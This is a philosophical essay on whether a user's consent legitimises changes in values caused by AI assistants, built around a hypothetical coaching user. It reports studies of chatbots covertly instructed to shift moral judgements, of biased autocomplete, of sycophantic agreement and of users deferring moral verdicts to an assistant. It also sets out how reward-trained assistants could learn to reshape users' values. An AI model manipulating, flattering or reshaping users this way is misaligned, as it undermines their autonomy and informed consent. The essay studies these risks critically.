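# Whether Individual Consent Can Legitimise Changes in Values Caused by AI

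## What consent does and what it means for values to change

A person who consents to something permits what would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon needs consent before an operation, and a researcher needs it before an experiment. Many people now talk every day with AI assistants that advise and encourage them, and these conversations can change what people care about as well as what they know. Users have normally agreed to something before their first conversation. Whether that agreement makes a later change in their values acceptable depends on what consent does and on what it means for values to change.

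Suppose Ines, a forty-year-old accountant, wishes she cared less about promotion and more about her friends. Her AI assistant has a coaching setting for this, which she switches on in January. Over the year the assistant reminds her of birthdays, praises the evenings she spends away from work, and weighs every offer of overtime against the goal she chose. By December she has turned down a post she would have fought for a year earlier, and she does not regret it. She has also left the choir she sang in for ten years, lost interest in local politics, and come to think that her sister, who works very long hours, is wasting her life. Nobody mentioned the choir, politics or her sister in January. Ines says she is content and would switch the setting on again.

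Ines is invented, but companies already advertise products like hers. In July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promised an AI that would help each user "grow to become the person you aspire to be". In August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* described an agent that understands "everything you care about" and works around the clock on its user's relationships, health and career. The earlier promise goes further, because an AI that helps Ines become somebody else influences her future values, while an agent that understands what she cares about can serve the values she already has.

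### Consent as a power

When Ines pressed the switch, she used a power that Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares to magic. A person can change other people's rights and obligations just by making a decision. A promise binds the person who makes it, while consent allows someone else to do what they otherwise may not. In one of Hurd's examples, an invitation turns a trespass into a dinner party.

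According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing a particular thing to her, under a certain description. Her consent permits only the act so described. A patient who lets a doctor examine a mole has not let the doctor cut it out. Consent also releases the other party only from duties owed to the person who gives it, so Ines cannot waive a duty that somebody owes to her sister.

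Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an outward signal. Hurd thinks the state of mind is what matters, while medical practice also requires some behaviour, such as a signature. The difference is important for a switch in a settings menu, because a user can tap it, and so give a clear signal, without having made any decision about their values.

Saying yes does not always give the permission it appears to give. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) says the central question is how informed, free and competent the person consenting must be. Bioethicists call consent valid when it meets all these conditions.

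Competence is the capacity to make the decision in question. When a patient lacks it, doctors turn to a proxy or to instructions the patient left earlier. Ines is competent by any ordinary standard.

The information requirement is harder to define. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life. People may also fail to understand what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people who join clinical trials do not understand that they may receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation.

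Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained by force or threats. Someone who hands his wallet to a robber gives the robber no right to it, even if he does so eagerly. The effect of milder influence is disputed. A doctor may put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make it sound better, and how much this framing weakens the patient's consent remains an open question. An AI assistant's coaching consists largely of framing, repeated daily for as long as the setting stays on.

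### Autonomy in two senses

Most accounts of why consent can change what others may do to us appeal to autonomy. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that people need this power to live lives of their own making. If a woman's yes or no made no difference to what others may do to her sexually, that part of her life would not be of her own making, and the same goes for her property and much else.

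Enoch distinguishes two values that are both usually called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is having the matter settled in line with one's own deep commitments. The two usually coincide, but a state might violate a citizen's sovereignty without alienating her by imposing, without asking her, a policy that fits her principles perfectly. The opposite case is harder to construct, and Enoch offers one with some hesitation. A person who believes deeply in sexual modesty decides, in a weak moment, to sleep with the man she is having a drink with. She has the last word, but the outcome goes against what she most cares about.

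Ines kept her sovereignty all year, since she could have turned the setting off on any day. Non-alienation is harder to judge. Her life in December fits the commitments she had by then, but losing the choir is a loss by the commitments she had in January, and the assistant helped to change them. Testing whether a life matches a person's commitments cannot, without some addition, show whether those commitments are sound. Enoch recognises this gap and holds that not every deep commitment is enough for non-alienation, especially where injustice has produced an adaptive preference, one a person has because the favoured option was available and the alternative was not.

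Consent may not rest entirely on autonomy either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts. His refusal is uninformed, so it is hard to call it autonomous, yet the staff may not force the operation on him. A refusal can therefore bind other people even when consent based on the same poor understanding would be invalid. Doubts about whether people can validly consent to AI changing their values do not justify changing Ines's values without asking her, or continuing after she refuses.

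### When a change is a change in values

Some apparent changes in values are really changes in belief. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, in which Nora Ammann argues that designers of AI systems must treat human values as changeable, gives the example of a person who likes chocolate and wants a yellow box because she thinks there are chocolates in it. When she finds the box empty, she stops wanting it but still likes chocolate. To tell whether Ines's values have changed, we can ask whether her preference would have changed if her beliefs about the facts had stayed the same. If she turned down the post because she learned that it meant sixty-hour weeks, she acted on new information, but if she would now turn it down on any terms because rank has stopped mattering to her, her values have changed.

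Ammann distinguishes three forms of value change:

- Replacement: a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat.
- Development: someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well.
- Refinement: someone who understood honesty as not saying false things comes to include misleading people by other means.

In each case the person's values could have turned out differently. If the outcome had been inevitable, it would be better to say that the person had the value all along and it only now became apparent.

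Ammann rejects the sceptical view that nobody's deepest values ever change. On that view, a man who learns to love poetry has found a new source of pleasure, and pleasure is what he wanted all along. Ammann answers that one can always postulate a deeper value behind any change, so the theory is compatible with every outcome. It could not have predicted whether the man would take to poetry or to jazz. This defeats the general claim, but in a single life it can still be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed or she has only learned new facts about how to satisfy them. Ines's assistant, for example, may have given her true facts about loneliness and health in the same sentences in which it praised her for staying in with friends.

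A second distinction, between induced change and value drift, matters more for consent. An induced change is a single change that somebody meant to bring about, through one programme or one conversation, with a before and an after. Value drift is gradual, and nobody decides on it as a whole. Ines's cooling towards promotion is an induced change that she asked for, and her loss of interest in the choir is drift. Consent is hard to apply to drift because people consent to an act under a particular description, and drift involves no single act to describe.

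Consenting to each step of a gradual change in values does not obviously make the whole change legitimate. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. The first pill may seem worth taking, given the good the money could do. But Gandhi is then slightly less troubled by murder when he considers the second pill, and less troubled still with each one after that. He understands and accepts every step, yet he may end up as someone the original Gandhi would have given anything not to become.

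### Legitimacy and the three jazz lovers

Judging such changes by their results is difficult because the results include a new standard of judgement. Ines has lost something by the values she held in January, but not by those she held in December. Ammann therefore asks about the process. A value change is legitimate when the way it came about meets certain standards, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it took office and still govern badly.

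Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel finds jazz boring and once dozed through part of a concert he attended with a friend who loves it. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and slowly he begins to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to convert its members. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video platform shows next, starts showing Finley clips about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

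All three end up loving the same music, so any moral difference between them must come from how they got there. Ammann thinks it depends on self-determination, and on whether the person could correct course along the way by slowing, stopping or redirecting the process. Daniel could have quit at any point. His change also fits what Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls aspiration, in which a person acquires new values through her own work rather than merely undergoing a change. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then wore away her ability to leave.

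Finley's case falls between these two. Nobody coerced Finley, but unlike the person in the jazz case, Finley had no earlier inkling to follow up, and the company chose clips more to make money than to broaden viewers' horizons. Compulsive viewing can also weaken a person's capacity to stop and reconsider. Ammann calls the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and concedes that self-determination does not cover everything that matters and is only a starting point, to be tested against cases from parenting and education. The criterion is therefore clearest in cases that few people needed it to judge, and less clear for AI assistants, which resemble Finley's recommender far more than a cult that uses drugs.

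The criterion also has a drawback, which Ammann accepts. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, because the people affected would have had no part in the change. A reader who cares only about good outcomes will find this perverse. The case for accepting the drawback is that whoever builds such a button also decides which values it instils, and later buttons may instil values other than opposition to war.

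Researchers who study real conversations already need such a rule. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, sets out criteria for when an AI has distorted a user's value judgements. It excludes genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values, even if their position has moved. Reflection separates learning from distortion here, because Elsa, after her conversion, would also feel that a love of jazz represents her.

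### The argument that consent is not enough

Put together, these ideas yield an argument against treating one person's consent as sufficient.

1. Consent legitimises a change in a person's values only if whoever asks for it has not already shaped the standpoint from which she answers.
2. It does so only if she can grasp what will change.
3. It does so only if the people whom the change affects are the people who consent.
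4. Value drift that AI systems bring about often breaks one or more of these conditions.
5. So individual consent, taken alone, is often not enough to make such drift legitimate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is modest. Consent may still be necessary, and something else, such as a group's consent through an agreed procedure, could make the changes legitimate.

Work on machines that people treat as companions supports the premise about the standpoint. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots, holds that if a system has steered a user towards a decision in ways she may not notice, giving her more information cannot make the result consent, because the decision was never hers. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In one, the system presents pressure as care, gently repeating a warm recommendation until the option feels like the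 user's own idea. In the other, it gradually takes over judgements that she used to make for herself. Both can leave her firm in her decision and entirely satisfied with it, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that the choice was hers.

But the premise is too strong. Every teacher, doctor and old friend who asks us for something has already shaped how we hear the question. The premise needs a narrower meaning, probably that the asker bypassed the person's judgement on the matter in question. That version doesn't undermine Ines's agreement in January, because the coaching had not begun. Her willingness in December to switch the setting on again is much more doubtful.

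The premise about grasping the change draws on what philosophers call transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which alter a person's values in ways she cannot understand beforehand. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) find a similar problem with personal data. Consent presupposes that people can specify what they allow, foresee roughly what will follow and withdraw later, but someone who lets a company record their voice can foresee very little of what a model may one day say in it. Their subject is data, but a year of daily conversation with an AI is at least as hard to describe in advance.

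Some philosophers think this asks for far too much. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to exercise their right to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. Others accept consent from people who know that they do not fully understand. These views explain why most consent to parenthood and surgery is valid, but they are less helpful in cases of drift. Ines agreed to care more about her friends, and on the minimal account that agreement is valid and covers the post she turned down. It does not cover the loss of the choir, which neither she nor anyone else had raised as a possibility.

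Meta's plans provide an example for the premise about who is affected. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, uses an agent that plans weekend recipes for him and his eight-year-old daughter and offers suggestions while they bake. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected that such an agent would "delegate things that other people savor". Whether or not she is right, a father can consent to this on his own behalf, but his consent does not cover changes in what his daughter comes to expect of an afternoon with him.

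The remaining claim, about how often AI-induced drift breaks the conditions, is partly factual. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, with effects that persisted for 14 days. The experiment shows that a system can do this when someone sets it up to do so, but not how much drift occurs in ordinary use, where nobody has picked a direction.

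### The view that agreement settles the matter

The opposing view is that a competent adult's agreement is enough. John Stuart Mill gave it its classic wording: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill's principle covers the mind as well as the body, so it would apply to changes in values. If Ines may consent to surgery, a religious retreat or ten years of psychoanalysis, it is not obvious why she may not consent to a software coach.

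Defenders can add that consent does not have to be wise to count. *The Scope of Consent* calls it radically discretionary, meaning that a person may give it for good or bad reasons, on a whim, or to impress her boss. A rule that discounted all consent with a doubtful history would discount nearly all consent, since nobody chooses their upbringing. Some philosophers hold that what matters is whether a person had a fair opportunity to choose well, even if she chose badly. Discounting Ines's consent would also let somebody else, such as a regulator or a company's ethics board, rule on what she may come to care about, which is a clear loss of sovereignty. Meta similarly argues that society should distribute very capable AI widely and let each person direct it.

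Enoch shows how the view goes wrong in Mill's own work. Mill strongly condemned Mormon polygamy but ruled out state coercion because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treated this as decisive without asking how the women's wills had been formed, though he does not claim to know whether the state should have stepped in. The sovereignty argument gives other people a strong reason not to override Ines, but it gives a much weaker reason to think that the company behind her assistant has done nothing wrong, because her right to make the final decision does not settle whether the company obtained her consent fairly.

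The discretion that *The Scope of Consent* describes also presupposes that the whim is the person's own. Defenders of individual choice will say that an assistant's influence is another part of a person's history, like the friend who took Daniel to hear jazz. Critics will say that it can be closer to what happened to Elsa, though more pleasant. Which side is right depends on how strongly these systems change people's values, how long the effects last and whether people notice, and the definition of consent can't settle those questions.

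## How AI systems change what individuals value

Psychologists and AI companies have begun to measure how AI systems change what people value. Some have instructed chatbots to change people's minds, some have had people write essays with biased software, and one team has searched real conversations for users who let the AI make moral judgements for them. The evidence is strongest for the influence of open argument in a single conversation. Slower kinds of influence are closer to what happened to Ines, but the evidence for them is weaker. They include repeated exposure, deference to a system's moral verdicts, and the narrowing of a person's values to ones that are easy to satisfy.

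### Persuasion in a single conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment with 53 people, with an average age of 23, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, participants read one sentence about bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

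In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating considerations, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to make amends. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up harm and neglected duties, and if it was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and prohibited it from revealing which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, the control condition, the same language model chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

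The table gives average immorality ratings for the 26 people who returned and had been pushed in both directions.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 people who returned had been pushed towards leniency at least once, and their average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. These are large effects for five minutes of conversation, but on average, people who had thought an act seriously wrong still thought so, a little less firmly.

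It is harder to say how much of the shift lasted the two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question twice, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so the drift could be mistaken for persuasion. To check, the researchers looked at control acts whose ratings had started on the same side of the midpoint. Just after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved. Over the next two weeks, though, the control ratings that had started high also fell, which closed some of the gap. The researchers describe the effect as growing over time, but found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later. The immediate effect is well supported, and some of it probably lasts two weeks.

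Participants' views on punishment moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control rounds had disappeared. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to try to change only immorality ratings, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response. Still, if someone's values had changed deeply, one would expect her view of what wrongdoers deserve to change too.

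The researchers conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, because they found the persuading chatbot and the chatting one about equally likeable and convincing. They do not report asking participants directly. This part of the result is weak, since a person can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is pushing her.

The experiment also may not have measured values. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement both ways, so the result shows little about anyone's firmest convictions. A participant who became more forgiving of the manager may have started to imagine family pressure that the one-sentence story never mentioned. By the test from the chocolate example, her beliefs about the case would have changed, but not her views on favouritism.

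The participants had signed consent forms agreeing to eight rounds of conversation with an AI. Nobody had told them that half of the conversations would aim to change their moral views. Psychologists often have good reason to hide the purpose of an experiment, but the participants' consent did not cover an attempt at persuasion that the description left out.

The researchers suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than persuasion by humans, since an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. Their own experiment had no human persuader for comparison, so this remains a guess.

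### Influence without an argument

An AI system can change someone's opinion without arguing with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that leaned towards one answer. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people took the assistant's side twice as often as those who had no AI help, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

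Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people (abstract in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). Participants wrote about public issues while an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

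PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that users' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggested words, and it was larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a plain list. The arguments seem to be more persuasive when people encounter them while writing their own opinions.

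Most participants did not realise that this had happened, and warning them that the assistant was biased did not prevent it. This matters for consent because disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden influence, and here it gave people little protection. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that more information cannot turn a steered decision into consent (see Section 1). These experiments give that argument some empirical support, at least for influence that people do not notice.

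The researchers biased the assistants on purpose and surveyed people after a single writing task, so the results do not show how long the shift lasts or how biased ordinary assistants are. A changed view on standardised testing also does not necessarily mean a change in what a person values for its own sake, since someone may value fairness throughout and change her mind about which policy is fair.

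### Repeated exposure

Most people who use an assistant use it again the next day, so a study of a single session leaves out repeated use, which may matter most. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an older experiment that came closer to habitual use. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never where it agreed. By the end, their own judgements had become more biased, even though the AI had given them no reasons for its answers.

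The experiment shows only that repetition can shift judgements of sadness in faces, which are not values. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the same thing might happen over months of ordinary conversation. People ask questions that reflect what they already believe, leave some of the mental work to the chatbot and tend to trust the result. The chatbot adapts to them and tends to agree. Each round makes the next one easier, so the person explores fewer alternatives and grows more confident without having learned anything new.

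Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call the outcome "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed move towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. Their examples mostly concern beliefs and habits of checking, and they offer the account as a set of conjectures to test, but it fits Ines's year well. Her assistant kept returning to the subject she had chosen, and the choir came up less and less, though nobody argued her out of it.

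Drift is hard to measure under their definition because, to know that Ines has drifted, we would need to know who she would have become without the assistant.

### Deference to the system's moral judgement

In the experiments so far, people did not ask to be influenced, but in real use they often do. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest study of this in practice. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models instead of reading the conversations themselves. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding work, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's grades fell within one step of a human's.

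Among other things, it graded the potential for "value judgment distortion", meaning how far a user was handing moral judgements to the AI. The grade is "none" if the AI helps a user work out what she thinks about leaving her partner, "moderate" if she regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong, and "severe" if she treats its judgement as better than her own across large parts of her life or on one grave matter. In a typical severe case, a user asks dozens of times whether her partner is manipulative and whether she handled a quarrel correctly. The AI calls him "toxic" and tells her to leave, and she accepts its judgement.

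Severe cases of this kind occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also counted conversations that could distort a user's picture of the facts or script her actions. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or society, and under 1 per cent of those about software work. If there are 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 10,000 severe cases a day.

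In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely argued with it. This gives some support to defenders of individual choice. A person who asks a friend "was I wrong?" gives the friend permission to answer, and it would be odd to say that the friend wrongs her by answering. The worry is about the cumulative effect of many such answers.

Besides measuring the potential for distortion, the researchers looked for conversations in which it had actually happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no signs that users' value judgements had been distorted.

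This is the clearest null result in the literature, but it is much less reassuring than it sounds because of how the researchers defined distortion. To separate distortion from genuine moral learning, they counted a case only if the transcript showed that the user had adopted a value from the AI, later expressed regret or discomfort about it, and blamed the AI's influence, as in "you convinced me, but that's not who I am." A user who says "I've decided" counts as a learner. This rule keeps the researchers from calling every change of mind a harm, but it also leaves out complete and lasting conversions, such as those of Ines and of Elsa, who is happy in her jazz cult.

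The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed a user who came to regret a verdict three months later and told her sister about it. They note this limitation and treat their figures for actual harm as a lower bound.

Their grading also does not count a conversation as distorting a user's value judgements if the AI mainly agrees with those the user has already voiced. This kind of influence may be common, and steady agreement can harden a view that would otherwise have softened. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people were less willing to make amends after talking to a flattering AI about a personal conflict. These people were not given a new value, but they may have lost a chance to doubt one they already held.

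The data come from one company's product, and about 60 per cent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Other assistants may attract different users and answer them differently.

### Value collapse

People can also keep the same name for a value while what they mean by it narrows. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that assistants could lead users away from the wide range of things they care about towards narrow goals that are easy to optimise. They call this value collapse, an existing term. In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant that she wants to live healthily. She may mean that she wants to enjoy moving about and have energy, but an assistant can most easily track biomarkers, such as blood measurements. After a year of encouraging reports, she may want good measurements instead.

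Something like this could have happened to Ines. She wanted to care more about her friends, which is a broad, vague goal. Her assistant could remind her of birthdays and praise evenings spent away from work. If she now judges a friendship by whether she has remembered the birthday, she still calls this caring about her friends, but it leaves out much of what she originally meant. Her new value would also be easier to live up to, which might partly explain her contentment.

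The argument conflates a company's crude picture of what its users want with a change in what those users value. A company may treat the wish for meaningful connection as a count of daily active users, while the users go on wanting exactly what they wanted before. Value collapse occurs in a user only if the crude picture then affects her through what the system shows, praises and reminds her of. Edelman and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but do not measure it. The experiments described above do not test for it either, because a rating from 1 to 9 can show that a judgement has moved but not that the value behind it has become poorer.

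### Accidental influence and influence that training rewards

Nobody at Ines's software company needs to have wanted her to leave the choir. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a post in the sequence on value change, Ammann examines how such changes come about, starting with firms that predict behaviour. Ammann draws on Hardt and colleagues (2022), who introduced the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to change the people who use its algorithm. They wanted a way to measure the dominance of digital platforms.

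A video platform predicts from past data what viewers like and shows them more of it. If it has a lot of performative power, it can also make its predictions come true by steering viewers towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Ammann argues that firms have a reason to do this, because predictable customers are worth more to advertisers, and that it makes people's values simpler and more uniform. An AI assistant might learn to serve its user better by narrowing her taste in food until she always asks for a burger and fries. Such changes fail Ammann's test of legitimacy because the people concerned took no real part in them.

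A commenter who has published research on recommender systems replied under the post that this emphasis is misplaced. The commenter wrote that most recommenders are short-sighted, picking the item the user is most likely to click on now without accounting for its later effects on her. Clickbait may get her to click but make her harder to predict. If such a system makes people's tastes more alike, it does so by accident, much as television changed how people took in information without being designed to.

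The commenter thinks a more troubling kind of influence arises when developers train a system on results that unfold over many steps. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward.

1. Developers write down a long-term objective for the assistant, such as the user's satisfaction over a year.
2. They cannot write down correctly which changes in the user's values are acceptable, because nobody yet knows how to do so.
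3. Training then favours whatever behaviour leads to high reward, and the user is part of the world that this behaviour can change.
4. So the assistant can learn to change the user's values in whatever way makes the reward easiest to obtain.

An assistant trained in this way on Ines's satisfaction could raise its score either by helping her reach her goals or by encouraging goals that are easy to reach. The objective does not distinguish between the two, so value collapse can happen without anyone being greedy. The commenter stresses that a wholly benevolent company would face the same problem, and therefore sees performative power more as a policy matter than as the core of the difficulty.

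Ammann largely agreed, but answered that whether influence is accidental depends on what one counts as the optimiser. A recommender may optimise only for the next click, while the company that runs it plans years ahead and keeps the versions that make money. Ammann added that an economy closely integrated with AI might come to steer people in this way even if no single system in it did. This seems right, and it means a company cannot excuse a change in its users' values as an accident of the software if it kept the software because of that change. The commenter's distinction is still more useful for engineers, since a better training objective can remove an incentive from a model but not from a business.

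*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether current training rewards this kind of influence. In its sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained directly on such ratings would reward the conversations in which people hand over their judgement. Companies usually train instead on the scores of a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models by writing 360 prompts that invited a bad answer, generating 32 answers to each, and checking which ones the model favoured. Selecting the answers it favoured did not much change the share that took over the user's judgement.

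That result is fairly encouraging, but it leaves one large gap. The test looked at single answers, whereas the commenter's argument is about rewards that arrive many steps later. A preference model might be neutral about each answer while a system trained on a year of user satisfaction was far from neutral. Edelman and colleagues add that more data of the same kind would not help, because a record of what people chose does not show why they chose it. In such a record, a user who reconsidered looks the same as one who was worn down.

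### Effects over years

Ines's change took a year. The longest follow-up in the experiments above was 16 days, and nobody knows whether the shift in moral ratings that remained then would last a year, or whether a year of conversations would produce a much larger one. The rated conversations in *Who's in Charge?* span a year, from late 2024 to late 2025, and the share with potential for distortion rose over that time. But the paper compares different conversations from different months and does not follow the same people, so the rise could reflect changes in the assistant, in its users, or in which users left ratings.

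Two groups have run randomised trials of longer AI use, and neither found a lasting benefit to users' wellbeing. One, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also found that people readily follow personal advice from an AI. These results do not show whether anyone's values changed, but the lack of a lasting benefit counts against the assumption that people who let an AI guide them will at least be happier for it.

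A proper test would compare people who use an assistant for several years with similar people who do not. The commenter under Ammann's post proposes a similar standard for AI systems, called "natural preference shifts", which judges what a system does by the values the person would have had without it. This standard would protect Ines from becoming someone she would otherwise have disliked. The commenter admits that it would also stop an assistant from causing good changes that would not have happened without it. The change Ines asked for is one of these. A trial would also be difficult to run because the comparison group would have to live apart from the assistant's influence. If Lopez-Lopez and colleagues are right that drift can pass through families and friends to people who never use a chatbot, Ines's sister could not serve as the comparison for Ines.

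## Consent given before, during and after a change in values

Even if we could measure exactly how much the assistant had changed Ines's values, we would still have to decide whether her agreement before, during or after the change should count. She switched the setting on in January, left it on all year and says in December that she would do it all again. But by then she no longer wants some of the things she wanted in January, and her earlier and later selves would disagree about the choir. Philosophers have argued for giving authority to the earlier self, the later self or whichever self is present at the time. Computer scientists have since worked out what an AI system would do if it served each of them.

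### Before the change

The main doubt about consent given before a change concerns the transformative experiences from Section 1, such as becoming a parent. In *Transformative Experience* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing a dramatically new experience can know very little about what their future will be like for them.

Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) opens with Dracula offering you a single chance to become a vampire. His minions have answered all your worries and think the choice is easy, but they are all vampires. Their contentment may mean that a vampire's life is good, or only that becoming a vampire makes people like being one, and you cannot find out which without becoming one yourself. Even the direction of a change can be hard to foresee. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that fighting in a war may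 make one person kinder and another more callous, and may hardly change a third.

Ines's choice was less mysterious than this, because she already had friends and knew roughly what it would be like to see more of them. She did not know about the side effects, but a company could tell new users what share of earlier users had given up an old hobby within a year of switching the coaching on. Unlike the minions' enthusiasm, that figure would not depend on the judgement of people whom the product had already changed. Ines still could not have known what it would be like not to miss the choir. Prior consent to a change in values can therefore never be fully informed, but it can be much better informed than hers was, and a company that withholds such figures cannot use the unpredictability of the future as an excuse.

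### After the change

After a change in values, a person knows what the change is like, but the change may have helped produce their approval of it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, nevertheless argues that consent given after an act can make the act permissible. This would be useful in emergency medicine, for example, where an unconscious patient cannot agree to take part in a trial. Chwang tries to show that each objection to subsequent consent applies equally to prior consent, which everyone accepts. For instance, people may view an event too favourably in hindsight, but they also do so in advance.

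The defence relies on a distinction between consent and gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner may later be glad it happened and still demand compensation for the soaked belongings. On Chwang's account, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up one's right to complain or claim compensation. People can do this afterwards as easily as beforehand, even if they would have preferred the thing not to happen.

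On this account, Ines's contentment in December is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. Chwang adds that having no attitude to an act is different from not minding it. Ines has no attitude to the assistant's part in her leaving the choir, because she has never thought about it. She may consent in December to the coaching she knows about, but not to an influence she has not noticed.

The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer raised the best-known objection, that endorsing an act afterwards comes too late to permit it. A person keeps a right until she gives it up. If the company wronged Ines in March, it is hard to see how anything she says in December could make the act permissible.

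Chwang offers two replies. If the rightness of an act depends on what actually happens, there is nothing mysterious about a later event affecting whether an earlier act was permissible, just as a borrower can get a loan today because of a future repayment. If it depends instead on what the person acting has good reason to expect, a well-founded expectation of consent is enough. Chwang illustrates this with Mill's example of an officer who seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. The officer can safely assume that the man won't mind.

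Neither reply fully meets the objection. Chwang suggests that subsequent consent may be a kind of forgiveness, but we forgive people for wrongs, and an act that someone has consented to does not wrong her. The bridge example works because the man already wanted to stay alive before anyone seized him, and the officer was predicting that preference. An assistant that changes someone's values may be predicting a preference that it is about to create.

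The appeal to expectation is also risky when a company with records of a million earlier users holds the expectation. Chwang accepts that, on this version, consent strictly conveys no power and the authority comes from the justified expectation. The company could then gain permission to change its next user by accurately predicting that she will not mind. The better its assistant became at making users content, the safer that prediction would be.

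Chwang recognises this danger in the case of a mad scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he does to them. Chwang answers that some ways of causing later consent are illegitimate because they bypass the person's rational faculties, and that brainwashing someone beforehand would spoil prior consent just as much. That is true, but Chwang deliberately leaves open which ways are legitimate. Subsequent consent may therefore be possible in principle, but in Ines's case nearly everything depends on whether her consent was caused in a legitimate way.

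### "I'll be glad I did it"

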